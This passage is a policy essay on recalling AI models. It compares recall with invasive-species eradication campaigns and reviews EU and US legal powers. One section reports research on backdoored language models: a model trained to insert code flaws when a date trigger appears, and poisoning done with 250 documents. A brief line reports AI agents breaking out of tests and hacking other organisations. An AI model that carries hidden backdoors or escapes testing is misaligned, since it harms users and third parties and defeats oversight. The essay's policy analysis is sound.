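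American officials had confirmed 45 animal cases of screwworm by 10 August. The count reached 116 by 6 November (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*) and 128 six days later (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). By 4 December there were 218 cases, with 163 in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona (Texas Business Brief, 2026, *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas*). Texas had 37 new cases in the final week, up from 24 and 13 in the two weeks before. The count is rising fast, but it is still tiny compared with the 230,000 cases the country had in 1935, so officials may yet stop the fly from becoming established.

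There aren't enough sterile flies. In June Dudley Hoskins, a senior official at the Department of Agriculture, told Texas legislators that the government could not push the screwworm back south without 500 million of them, the Texas Tribune reported. The Mexican plant that closed in 2012 could have bred that many in a week. The Panama plant now makes about 100 million a week. A second plant, with a planned capacity of 60 to 100 million a week, opened in Chiapas, Mexico, in June. By September the two had supplied the billionth fly released into Texas, according to Christensen's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. The largest new plant, in Texas, should eventually add up to 300 million, but it was still under construction in August. The shortage was still hampering the response at the end of November, according to *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026).

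Between October 2023 and May 2026 the department committed about $1 billion in emergency funds to fighting the screwworm, as much as it would have spent on the barrier in 50 years. Most of the money is for the Texas plant. Closing the border to Mexican cattle is also expensive, because American ranchers have historically bought more than a million of them a year. The department's inspection service scheduled four ports in Arizona and New Mexico to reopen between August and November under an inspection protocol (USDA APHIS, 2026). All four have reopened, but the ports in Texas remain closed.

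Hidden copies of an open-weight model, like the flies in South America, could be a source of reinvasion. If an office relied on download sites to block a recalled model, the sites would have to keep blocking it for as long as the model was dangerous, even after several years without an upload.

### Three ways a recalled model can come back

If someone uploads the same file again, a download site can recognise it by its checksum, which makes this the easiest kind of return to block. Planners moved the screwworm barrier to Panama because the land there is narrow. Similarly, a few filters at big download sites can cover much of the traffic, but people can still share the file by other means.

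Someone may also upload a derivative, and a popular model has many. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, in its spring 2026 review of open-source AI. The count exceeded 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. These figures cover the whole family, so a recall of one Qwen model would involve fewer derivatives. But they omit private derivatives and those whose makers don't declare which model they started from.

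Reviewing 200,000 models for ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, or about 18 years for one person working full time. Software can do much of the checking, but an office can't safely skip the derivatives that look harmless, because a model fine-tuned to summarise legal letters, for example, usually keeps most of the original's other abilities, including any dangerous ones.

Another developer may train a different model with the same abilities. The new model contains none of the recalled weights, so a checksum or a test of descent will correctly find no match. An order that names only the recalled model and its derivatives wouldn't cover it either.

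Eradication teams face this problem too, because removing one invasive species can make room for another. After a team cleared Norway rats from Mokoia Island in New Zealand, mice became far more numerous. On Motupao, another New Zealand island, a team removed Pacific rats to protect a native snail, but a foreign snail then multiplied at the native snail's expense. The rats had not returned to either island.

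#### How soon an equivalent appears

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale and uses it to measure how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed models, whose weights the public can't download. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it compared Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, with the leading American models, nearly all closed. The Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at less than a year.

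All of these estimates predate the models of autumn 2026, so the current lag may be different. They also measure general ability, and an open-weight model can match a closed one on average but still be much worse at the ability that prompted the recall, such as finding flaws in software. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practice.

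The lag between open-weight and closed models is the right figure for the recall of a leading hosted model, because it estimates how soon people will be able to download something as capable. Rival companies may offer an equally capable hosted model sooner, but a government can have that switched off too. For the recall of an open-weight model, the right figure is the time until another developer publishes weights of the same quality. If several developers are about equally advanced, that may take weeks, or an equivalent may already be out.

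### The argument that recall is pointless

Critics of recall can use these figures to argue that it would do little to reduce harm. It makes no difference to victims which model harms them, and another model with the same abilities is either available already or will be within months. A recall would also be expensive and take a useful product away from people who did nothing wrong.

Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it objected that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The argument is very strong when an equally capable model is available to the same people on the same terms, because attackers can then switch models and a recall prevents almost nothing.

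The objection that an equivalent model would replace a recalled one is weaker when no equivalent exists yet, partly because the recall can affect how soon one appears. An early recall leaves rivals less time to distil the original. Seeing a government recall a competitor's model might also make a developer reconsider publishing an equivalent, or hurry to publish one to win the competitor's customers.

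#### What a delay is worth

Suppose a model causes the same amount of harm every month until defenders have made its dangerous ability harmless, for example by repairing the software flaws it can exploit. That takes D months. An equivalent that anyone can use appears after G months. The recall takes a months to carry out and then stops a share c of the harmful use. It works only from month a until either the equivalent or the defences arrive, so the share of the total harm that it prevents is

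c × (min(G, D) − a) / D,

or zero if the equivalent arrives before the recall is finished. With a recall that takes one month and stops 80% of harmful use, the results are as follows.

| Months until defences are ready | Equivalent after 3 months | After 7 months | After 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 67% | 67% |
| 12 | 13% | 40% | 73% |
| 60 | 3% | 8% | 17% |

Recall therefore does the most good when defenders can prepare in about the time an equivalent model takes to appear, or less. Companies can often repair a software flaw within months of learning about it, so a delay of seven months could prevent much of the damage. Defences against a new pathogen may take many years, in which case the same delay prevents only a small part of the expected harm. Preventing that small part could still justify a recall if the harm is an epidemic.

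A recall that stops 80% of the harmful use of an open-weight model within a month would be exceptionally good. The operator of a hosted model can stop all use on its own and its partners' servers within a day. If defences took six months to prepare and an equivalent model took seven months to appear, recalling the hosted model would prevent nearly all of the harm.

The screwworm campaign supports the case for delay. The fly returned to Texas after decades of absence, but by then ranchers had saved far more than the campaign cost. Each year without the fly was a benefit in itself, whether or not defences improved in the meantime. Likewise, if a model helps people commit fraud, a few months with less fraud are a benefit even if fraud later returns to its old level.

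However, the campaign shows that people may waste the time they gain. Over four decades of freedom from the fly, the governments closed two of their three big sterile-fly plants, so they were less ready for it in 2023 than they had been in 1980. A recall office could make the same mistake if it assumed the recall had solved the problem. Software companies would have to use the months before an equivalent model appeared to find and repair the flaws.

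The recall itself can slow down the people who repair software, because they can use the same model as attackers to find flaws. If both groups lose it, D gets longer. The operator of a hosted model can avoid this by keeping it available to approved defenders. In late June, for example, the US government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because people who aren't approved already have copies.

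#### Recalling a defect

The argument from replacement assumes that the authority objects to an ability that many models will share. But a developer may want to recall a model because something is wrong with that model in particular. OpenAI, for example, rolled back a GPT-4o update because it made the model flattering, and that reason didn't depend on what other companies' chatbots did.

A backdoor is a more serious defect. A model with one behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, then does something its users don't want. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the unwanted behaviour taught some of them to recognise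 the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

An attacker may not need access to the developer's systems. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor by adding just 250 documents to the training data. The same number was enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant.

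If a developer discovers such a backdoor after release, equally capable rivals are a reason to recall the model, because users can switch to one of them and lose little. Car makers recall cars with faulty brakes even though other firms sell cars. Users also have good reason to cooperate. Somebody who uses a model to write malware will hide it from a recall office, but a bank that learns its coding assistant may be inserting flaws will want to get rid of it, just as cotton growers wanted to get rid of the bollworm and helped to eradicate it.

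A partial recall also helps more when a model has a backdoor. If 90% of users delete the model, they are safe from the backdoor, whatever the other 10% do with their copies. Copies on forgotten disks matter less too, as long as anyone who later loads one can find the warning. The exception is a backdoor that lets an attacker harm third parties, for instance by taking over agents that handle other people's money.

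Rival models are safe substitutes only if they don't have the same defect. A model trained separately won't inherit a backdoor from the recalled weights, but if two developers collected the same poisoned documents from the web, both their models could have it. The developer recalling a model also has to decide how much to announce. If it publishes the trigger, users can test their own models, but attackers can try it on every copy still in service.

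Derivatives are probably the hardest part of such a recall. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so the warning has to reach people who have never used the original. A hospital might run software from a supplier that fine-tuned a model made by merging the backdoored model with others. Unless somebody recorded each step, neither the hospital nor the supplier would know that the recall notice applied to them.

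## Attempts to reverse biological control releases

In a biological control release, people free a predator, parasite or disease to reduce a pest. They choose the species, expect it to do good, and want it to survive and spread without further help. This is the closest biological match to publishing a model's weights, which a developer does deliberately, because the model is useful, and in the hope that many people will use it. Most of the pests described so far spread by accident. Rats stowed away on ships, and coypus and gypsy moths escaped from people who meant to keep them.

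That independence is the main attraction of biological control. In 2010 High Country News, a magazine about the American West, reported that one California county's water department was spending about $300,000 a year on chainsaws and herbicides to fight tamarisk, a Eurasian tree that crowds riverbanks. A few hundred tamarisk leaf beetles cost little to release, and under the right conditions they can spread across tens of thousands of acres in three or four years.

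The main danger of biological control is its permanence. Daniel Simberloff, an environmental scientist at the University of Tennessee, told the Associated Press that people who have a problem with a chemical can stop spraying it, but that after a mistaken biological release "you can't call it back". Robert Flanders, a former head of the permit unit at APHIS, the US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, called approving a release permit "an irretrievable event". Simberloff's contrast also applies to AI models. A hosted model is like the chemical, because its developer has to keep supplying it and can stop, while published weights are like a released insect, because the developer can't call them back.

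### How often releases go wrong

Biological control researchers reply that serious harm is rare. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control*, reviewed 457 species, mostly insects, that people had released against weeds by 2008. They found records of 60 species (13.1%) attacking native plants, crops or other plants besides the target weeds. Many species were released in several countries, and 122 of the 1,517 separate releases (8.0%) led to such attacks.

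Most of the damage was limited, and fewer than 1% of releases did severe harm. Hinz and colleagues classified 132 cases. In 19 of them, insects that had eaten most of the weed fed for a few days or weeks on unrelated plants on which they couldn't breed. In 58, the insects spread to relatives of the weed but couldn't survive there without it. In 43, they could live on the other plant indefinitely. The remaining 12 were unclear. The share of releases that led to attacks on other plants fell from 14.8% in the years up to 1960 to 5.3% between 1991 and 2008, which Hinz and colleagues credit to better testing before release, stricter rules or both.

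These figures probably understate the harm. The review could include only recorded attacks, and the Associated Press found that APHIS didn't know what had happened to most of the insects it had approved, because it had no power to require monitoring. The review also leaves out indirect effects. In the 1970s, people released gall flies in Montana to control the weed spotted knapweed. Deer mice ate the larvae, multiplied, and ate the seeds of the native plants that the flies were supposed to protect.

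Simberloff was talking about what people can do after a mistake, so the 1% figure doesn't rebut him even if it's right. Irreversible mistakes accumulate. If each release had an independent 1% chance of doing severe and permanent harm, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 releases did so. But refusing to release anything also has drawbacks. Mark Hoddle, an entomologist at the University of California, Riverside, told the Associated Press that the alternatives to biological control are to let the invader do its damage or to spray heavily.

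The figure is also a poor guide to AI models because researchers choose weed-control insects that eat one weed and little else, whereas people want open-weight models because they can do many different things. The models are more like the generalist predators that people used to release with little testing. In 1935, for example, Australian sugar researchers imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young in Queensland. The toads did little to control the beetles in the cane, but they eat almost any small animal and poison many of the predators that try to eat them. They have since spread across northern Australia, and nobody has a method that could remove them from the mainland.

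### Mongooses on Amami-Oshima

The small Indian mongoose is another generalist, and people managed to remove it from Amami-Oshima, a large Japanese island (712 square kilometres) that is mountainous and mostly forested. In 1979 someone released about 30 mongooses from Okinawa there, hoping they would eat the habu, a venomous snake, and the rats that ate the islanders' sugar cane. But mongooses hunt by day, while the snakes and rats come out at night, according to the history of the project by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The mongooses ate native animals instead, including the Amami rabbit, which lives only on this island and a neighbouring one.

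By 2000 there were about 10,000 mongooses on roughly half of the island. Those two counts show how fast they had multiplied. If 30 animals become 10,000 in 21 years, then

30 × L²¹ = 10,000,

so L is the 21st root of 333, or about 1.32. The population had grown by an average of 32% a year. By the removal condition, trappers had to take more than 1 − 1/1.32, or about 24%, of the mongooses every year to reduce their number.

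The result hardly depends on the count. *Evaluating the “recovery level” of endangered species without prior information* gives a lower estimate of 5,400 to 6,800 mongooses for 2000, which implies growth of 28–29% a year and a threshold of 22–23%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the survivors of a trapping campaign would breed at the same rate. Local governments had been trapping mongooses since 1993, so the population would presumably have grown faster without trapping. The Ministry of the Environment's *Declaration of the Eradication of the Small Indian Mongoose* (2024) gives an average litter of 2.26. If every female raised one such litter a year and no mongoose died, L would be about 2.1 and the threshold 53%. The real threshold was probably between 24% and 53%.

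#### Why bounties failed

In 2000 the government began a full-scale campaign that paid local trappers for each mongoose. The catch was 9,960 in four years, or about 2,500 a year (Yamada and Sugimura 2004). A starting population of 10,000 would have grown to 13,200 within a year, and a catch of 2,500 would have been only 19% of that, below the threshold for shrinking the population. On the lower population estimates, the first year's catch would have been 28–36%, above the threshold. Monitoring showed that mongooses were becoming scarcer, so the lower estimates may be closer to the truth.

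The value of r was an average, and it varied with where a mongoose lived. The trappers worked mainly along the roads, and a mongoose has such a small home range that one living in the mountains might never come near a roadside trap. For those mongooses, r was close to zero. The ministry found that roadside trapping did not shrink the area mongooses occupied.

Paying a bounty for each mongoose gave nobody a reason to eradicate them. A bounty trapper earns most where mongooses are common and easy to reach. As they become scarcer, he earns less for each day's work, and a week spent searching a mountain for the last pair would not be worth his time. The English coypu trappers, by contrast, stood to receive their largest payment for completing the eradication.

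#### Traps, cameras and dogs

A law on invasive species came into force in 2005, and the ministry set up a professional team called the Amami Mongoose Busters. The team placed more than 30,000 traps over almost the whole island, enough for one about every 150 metres if evenly spaced. From 2008 to 2020, about 5,500 traps were working on an average day, which adds up to more than two million trap-days a year. The team added tube-shaped traps that killed the mongoose, then designed a longer version that caught fewer of the island's rare spiny rats.

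More than 300 automatic cameras showed where mongooses remained. From 2008 the team also used dogs to track mongooses by scent to their burrows, where handlers tried to catch them. The dogs helped find animals that avoided traps.

Even so, in 2016 the team found a small group that neither traps nor dogs could deal with because it was living under nets that hold back falling rocks on a roadside slope. A group like that could have repopulated the island. In April 2017 and again in March 2018, the team put out bait containing diphacinone, a poison for rats and mice, taking care that other animals didn't eat it. Afterwards the cameras there photographed no more mongooses.

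In April 2018 Masahiro Nishi, who had joined the team in 2005, trapped what proved to be the last mongoose. He thought at the time that it might be. It was the only one caught between April 2017 and March 2019, in more than four million trap-days, and the old scheme would have paid a single bounty for all that work.

The team kept searching just as hard from April 2018 to March 2024. The dogs and their handlers walked 14,789 kilometres in that time without finding a mongoose. Two statistical models then gave probabilities of absence of 98.9% and 99.7%, and the ministry declared the species eradicated on 3 September 2024.

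By then, 45 years after the release, trappers had caught more than 32,000 mongooses, over 1,000 for each one released. If the population would otherwise grow by 32% a year, reducing it from 10,000 to zero in 18 years requires removing an average of about 55% a year, more than twice the threshold. At 30% a year, eradication would have taken about 115 years. *The Effect of the Small Indian Mongoose* puts the cost of trapping on Amami and Okinawa together at more than $14 million, and years of work still remained when it was written.

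Before the eradication on Amami, nobody had removed an established mongoose population from an island much bigger than one square kilometre. Native rabbits, rats, frogs and birds have been recovering as the mongooses have disappeared. But Okinawa still has mongooses, and one could reach Amami in ship cargo. The ministry therefore plans to keep watching with cameras and dogs, and to act at once if a mongoose turns up.

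### The tamarisk leaf beetle

The American programme against tamarisk began more cautiously than the mongoose release. Researchers studied the beetles in mesh cages, and APHIS permitted open releases only after assessing the risks. It was concerned about the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird that often nests in tamarisk where the tree has replaced native willows. When APHIS began distributing beetles in 2005, it promised not to release any within 200 miles (about 320 kilometres) of the bird's known critical habitat. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit filed to protect endangered southwestern willow flycatcher* reports a second assurance, that the beetles could not survive south of 37 degrees north because the summer days there are too short.

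Both safeguards failed. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, APHIS staff let officials from southern Utah collect beetles from an approved nursery further north in 2006. The officials released them near the Virgin River, where flycatchers nest. Scientists knew that the beetles might adapt to shorter days but had expected this to take at least a decade. By 2008 the beetles had reached active nesting territory, a couple of miles from the release site.

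The beetles strip the trees in early summer, just after the birds have nested, exposing the nests to sun and predators. In 2009, 13 of 15 nests (87%) in the affected area failed, compared with the usual 40–50%. The sample is small, but if each nest had an independent 50% chance of failing, 13 or more would fail only about one time in 270. The next year the birds nested in willows instead, so the long-term harm may be smaller than the first season suggested.

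APHIS ended the programme on 15 June 2010, partly because of a lawsuit. *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar* (Dowdy, 2010), a memo to state officials, announced that the agency had closed the programme in 13 states, cancelled every permit to release beetles or move them between states, and stopped issuing new ones. Anyone who moved beetles without permission could be fined up to $250,000. APHIS planned further surveys of the tamarisk and native plants, but the memo did not require anyone to remove beetles already released.

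The withdrawal made it illegal to take beetles to states that had none, such as Idaho and Washington, and led land managers in Montana to drop their plans to use them. But High Country News estimated, by adding up local reports, that the beetles had already defoliated tamarisk on at least 11 million acres (about 44,500 square kilometres). They were also spreading without human help, and advanced another 20 miles down the Virgin River that year.

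Conservation groups went back to court in 2013, saying the beetles were spreading into the flycatcher's nesting areas in southern Utah, Nevada and northern and western Arizona. They wanted APHIS to plan and pay for new willows and cottonwoods, which would give the birds somewhere to nest but would not remove the beetles. APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* still urges landowners not to spread the insect, and says that just over half of the flycatcher's known breeding territories depend at least partly on tamarisk.

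A recall would also have had opponents, because many people didn't think the release had been a mistake. Along parts of the Colorado River, native willows grew better once the beetles had attacked the tamarisk. Tom Dudley, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought APHIS was putting individual birds ahead of the health of the whole river system. People who rely on an open-weight model may also doubt that it needs recalling.

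Dudley's own experiment was much easier to end because he had kept the beetles in cages, which stood over tamarisk trees in California's Owens Valley. When APHIS suspended his permits, he took the cages down with a screwdriver and a metal pole. The beetles inside had already died from the heat or been eaten by ants. A hosted model is similarly easy to withdraw because the developer never released its weights.

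### The cactus moth

The South American cactus moth was one of biological control's great successes before it became a pest. Its caterpillars hollow out the pads of prickly pear cacti. In Australia, where prickly pear had become a weed, the moth and another imported insect eliminated 90% of the cactus across millions of acres in ten years, according to the University of Texas.

In 1957 people also released the moth on Caribbean islands, this time to control native cacti. By 1989 it had reached Florida, either by flying from island to island or in shipments of ornamental plants. It now threatens native cacti there, including a critically endangered species. Hinz and colleagues, who generally defend biological control, say that nobody should have released the moth in the Caribbean and that people should have foreseen its arrival in the United States. In their review, 67 of the 457 species spread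 to other countries, either naturally or by accidental transport.

#### Two Mexican islands

In 2006 somebody found a cactus moth on Isla Mujeres, a small island off Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Inspectors found that the moth had infested most of the island's prickly pears, and then that it had also reached neighbouring Contoy. If it had crossed to the mainland, it could have threatened the crops of about 30,000 growers of prickly pear, a staple food there, and some three million hectares of wild prickly pear.

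The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Sterile Insect Technique Curtails Pest Threat to Mexico’s Opuntia Cactus Sector* describes the campaign, which the agency supported because it involved sterilising moths with radiation. Teams first set baited traps to find how far the moth had spread. They cut back infested cacti, removed other prickly pears that might feed the caterpillars, and planted ornamentals in their place. Once there were far fewer moths, they released sterile ones bred in the United States, as the bollworm programme did.

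Mexico declared the moth eradicated in October 2009, after three of its life cycles had passed without a detection. The country continued to monitor high-risk ports and other points of entry. In 2024 its plant health authority still listed the moth as eradicated, according to *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a record kept by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO).

#### The United States

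The sterile moths came from an American programme to stop the species from moving west along the Gulf coast. The IAEA called that programme a success, but the United States stopped releasing sterile moths in 2012, and by 2017 there were cactus moths in Texas. They then spread by as much as 30 miles a year, and by December 2024 they occupied 7.3 million acres of the state (about 29,500 square kilometres). It isn't clear how they got there, so further releases along the Gulf might not have kept them out.

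American policy is now to control the moth. APHIS's *South American Cactus Moth* lists six southeastern states under quarantine, not including Texas, and tells people in those states to remove and destroy infested cacti.

Researchers also want to release a South American wasp that lays its eggs in the cactus moth's caterpillars. The University of Texas, whose scientists helped develop the plan, expected the first releases in 2025. But APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* shows that the petition was still open for public comment until 10 October 2026. The wasp would be a second irreversible release to deal with the consequences of the first. Its supporters say it will attack only the cactus moth, and after 15 years of research they have much better grounds for saying so than the people who released mongooses had. Even if they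 are right, a parasite that depends on the moth is likely to reduce its numbers without eradicating it.

### Conditions for taking a release back

The cactus moth is the most useful case for comparison. People eradicated it in one place but failed to contain it in another, so the species alone can't explain the difference.

| Release | Area | Means of removal | Barrier to return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
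| Mongoose, Amami-Oshima | 712 km² | Traps, dogs and poison | Sea | Eradicated after 45 years |
| Cactus moth, Mexican islands | Two small islands | Removing cacti, then sterile moths | Sea | Eradicated in about three years |
| Cactus moth, United States | About 29,500 km² in Texas alone | Sterile moths until 2012, destroying infested cacti | None on land | Still established |
| Tamarisk beetle, United States | At least 44,500 km² defoliated by 2010 | None | None on land | Still established |

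On the Mexican islands, a team could inspect the cacti and remove most of the moth's food before releasing any sterile moths. Nobody could do that across southern Texas, where prickly pear is a dominant plant and wildlife depends on it. Larger areas also cost more to trap. Amami had about 42 traps per square kilometre. At that density, the area that tamarisk beetles had defoliated by 2010 would need almost 1.9 million traps, and nobody has invented a trap that works on an insect the size of a grain of rice.

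The two successful campaigns also had a second method for reaching animals that the main one missed. The Amami campaign put poison bait under the rockfall nets, and the Mexican campaign released sterile moths, which could find wild mates that no inspector had noticed. Finally, hardly anybody wanted these pests to stay. Japan could ban people from keeping or moving mongooses without much resistance, whereas American land managers were still asking for beetles when APHIS cancelled the permits.

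The developer of a published model knows exactly what it released and when, and can give a checksum for every file. Both successful campaigns lacked this advantage at the start. The Amami team had to estimate how many mongooses there were and how far they had spread, and the Mexican authorities didn't know the moth had arrived until it was all over Isla Mujeres. But the developer's records describe the original files and contain little information about who has copies now.

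In other respects the model is more like the beetle. It isn't confined to an island, its users want to keep it, and hidden copies have no scent for dogs to follow. It also spreads much faster than any of these animals. The mongooses took 21 years to reach a population of 10,000, while a model downloaded at gpt-oss-120b's rate passes 10,000 downloads, including repeats, in about two and a half hours.

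Time matters more in recalling a model than it did in eradicating mongooses from Amami. The Amami rabbit had survived the mongooses and could recover once they were gone, so eradication was well worth having even though it took decades. Experts could reasonably have called it hopeless in 2000, and an optimist could argue from its success that a persistent enough campaign might one day recall a model too. But a model recall that took even five years would probably come after attackers had made most of their use of the model and other developers had published better ones.

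## Who can order a recall and make it hold

A team with a method that kills every animal still needs permission to use it on every property where the animals might live. If an owner keeps the team out, the removal rate r on that land is zero, and the campaign fails because it cannot reach every animal.

### Why a few refusals are enough

Continuing control can work even when some landowners refuse access. If 5% refuse, most of the others still have fewer pests. Eradication requires access to every property, because pests from the untreated land will resettle the rest. In a district with 40,000 properties, 99.9% cooperation would still leave 40 where pests could survive.

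Owners may refuse to take part even if they support the goal. Someone with a single apple tree gains almost nothing from a pest-free valley and may lose the tree. Others expect the campaign to succeed without them. An organiser with no legal powers can offer money, but the last owner to sign knows that the campaign depends on them. If eradication is worth $10 million to the district, that owner can hold out for nearly all of it.

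#### Codling moths in British Columbia

In 1992 regional governments in British Columbia set out to eradicate the codling moth, whose caterpillars bore into apples and pears, from the province's southern fruit-growing valleys. *Twenty-five Years of Research Experience with the Sterile Insect Technique* (Thistlewood and Judd, 2019) describes a plan to release 40 sterile moths for every wild one and finish within six years, at a cost of 12 million Canadian dollars.

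The moth also breeds on trees outside the orchards, in gardens and parks and along roads, and the programme began with about 40,000 such sites. Its staff had removed more than 200,000 trees by 2000. In 2010 the moth still infested over a third of the 35,000 trees on the remaining sites.

By then the organisers had long since given up on eradication. According to the programme's own report, OKSIR's *Measuring Program Success 2025 Season End Results* (2026), eradication had proved much harder and more expensive than expected. The goal is now to keep infested fruit at or below 0.2% in more than 90% of the area. Public spending had reached 85 to 100 million Canadian dollars by 2019.

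The ecologists who listed clear authority as a requirement cited this programme as a campaign that lacked it, which is only partly right. Good Fruit Grower's *B.C.’s sterile insect release program evolves* reports that the province had passed legislation for the programme, whose staff could enter private land. They can now also force owners to remove abandoned orchards and wild fruit trees, according to OKSIR's *Measuring Program Success 2023 Season End Results* (2024). But such powers can be difficult to use against thousands of householders, whose property taxes helped pay for the work. Alan Clarke, a grower in Kelowna, sued in 2003, claiming that the programme had not enforced control on the land next door. He settled with his neighbour but won nothing from the programme, because nobody could prove where the moths in his apples had come from.

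The plan would probably have missed its deadline even if every owner had obeyed, because the sterile moths were sluggish in the cool springs and mated poorly. Managers also misread their progress. In 1997, 91% of orchards had no damage, and a third of the area was predicted to be clear by the end of 1999. But in 1998 traps caught wild moths at 70% of sites. Removing trees can work, though. Brazilian researchers who had visited British Columbia made it their main method, and Brazil eradicated the moth.

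Growers voted on the programme's future in about January 2006, and 65.5% chose to keep supporting it, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Ballot shows support for SIR program*. That majority was enough to continue control, but eradication would have needed the other third to cooperate as well.

#### Grey squirrels in Piedmont

In Italy a few objectors stopped a campaign through the courts. American grey squirrels were brought to Piedmont, in the north-west, in 1948, and native red squirrels die out where the grey ones settle. In May 1997 the National Wildlife Institute, a government body, began a trial eradication in a fenced park of 150 hectares at Racconigi. Staff caught the squirrels in live traps and anaesthetised them before killing them, a step they had added after consulting conservation and animal-rights groups. *The grey squirrel in Italy* (Genovesi, 2000) reports that they caught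 188 of an estimated 350 squirrels in about ten days.

In June three animal-rights groups took the institute's director and Genovesi, who ran the eradication trial, to court, and the trapping stopped. One charge was illegal hunting. The institute could do research and authorise other people's projects but had no power to carry out pest control itself, so the two sides argued over whether killing about 200 squirrels was research. In December 1999 a judge convicted both officials of illegal hunting and cruelty to animals. The case ended in July 2000 with an acquittal, according to Bertolino (2003), *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy*.

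By then the squirrels occupied about 880 square kilometres of Piedmont and had reached the Alps, and the institute no longer thought it could eradicate them. Their range later passed 2,000 square kilometres, according to Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019).

Genovesi was a defendant, so he had an obvious reason to blame the lawsuit. Catching half the squirrels in one fenced park doesn't show that his team could have cleared a region, and the animals were already spreading fast before the trial began. But if his team did have a chance of clearing the region, the three-year halt ended it. Officials in Genoa later did better by agreeing on a method with local groups. They removed almost all the squirrels from the area where they had been living by catching them, sterilising them and releasing them in an isolated city park.

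A long lawsuit would do similar damage to the recall of an open-weight model. If a court suspended the order for three years and downloads continued at gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million a month, the total would grow by more than 100 million, including repeats. The operator of a hosted model could still switch it off the day the case ended.

### Legal powers in late 2026

#### The European Union

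Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as the Commission's *Article 93* sets out. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The power took effect on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, such as Kimi K2, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

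*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a recall as the last step in a sequence. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, first demands documents, then tests the model, and only then asks for measures such as a recall. A provider can avoid a recall by offering to reduce the risk another way, and the Commission can make that offer binding. Christoph also warns that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

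EU enforcement takes time. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first tool. Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine. A developer that resisted could probably keep a model available for months, whereas Anthropic complied with the American order against Fable 5 in less than five hours.

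By 6 December nobody had reported a recall request. The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests that summer and hacked other organisations. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a recall power may not help with a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

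The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* shows. But the provider of a hosted model could presumably comply by cutting off only its European users. A fine is also a weak threat to a company with little income or property in Europe. OpenAI has many European customers, but a Chinese developer that gives its weights away may have few. American retaliation could also deter the Commission. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

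#### The United States

American officials have used broader powers. The June order took the form of an export control, barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Export controls restrict sending a technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners inside the country, but they generally don't cover technology that is already published. They might stop a developer from sending weights abroad, but they are little use once the weights are on a public site.

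The Commerce Department can also prohibit dealings in foreign technology that it considers a threat to national security. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, starting that September, from updating it. People who already had the software could legally keep using it. This withdrawal had much the same effect as a recall because antivirus software, unlike a model file, soon becomes useless without updates.

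In the summer of 2026, US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and some wanted to punish Chinese companies for allegedly distilling American models. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the model can run on computing platforms based on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips, so tighter controls on Nvidia's chips wouldn't stop people using it.

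The campaign seems to have worked. By August the government had a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. Critics reply that such a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since anyone abroad could still download the files. MacCarthy answers that most people download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach these companies.

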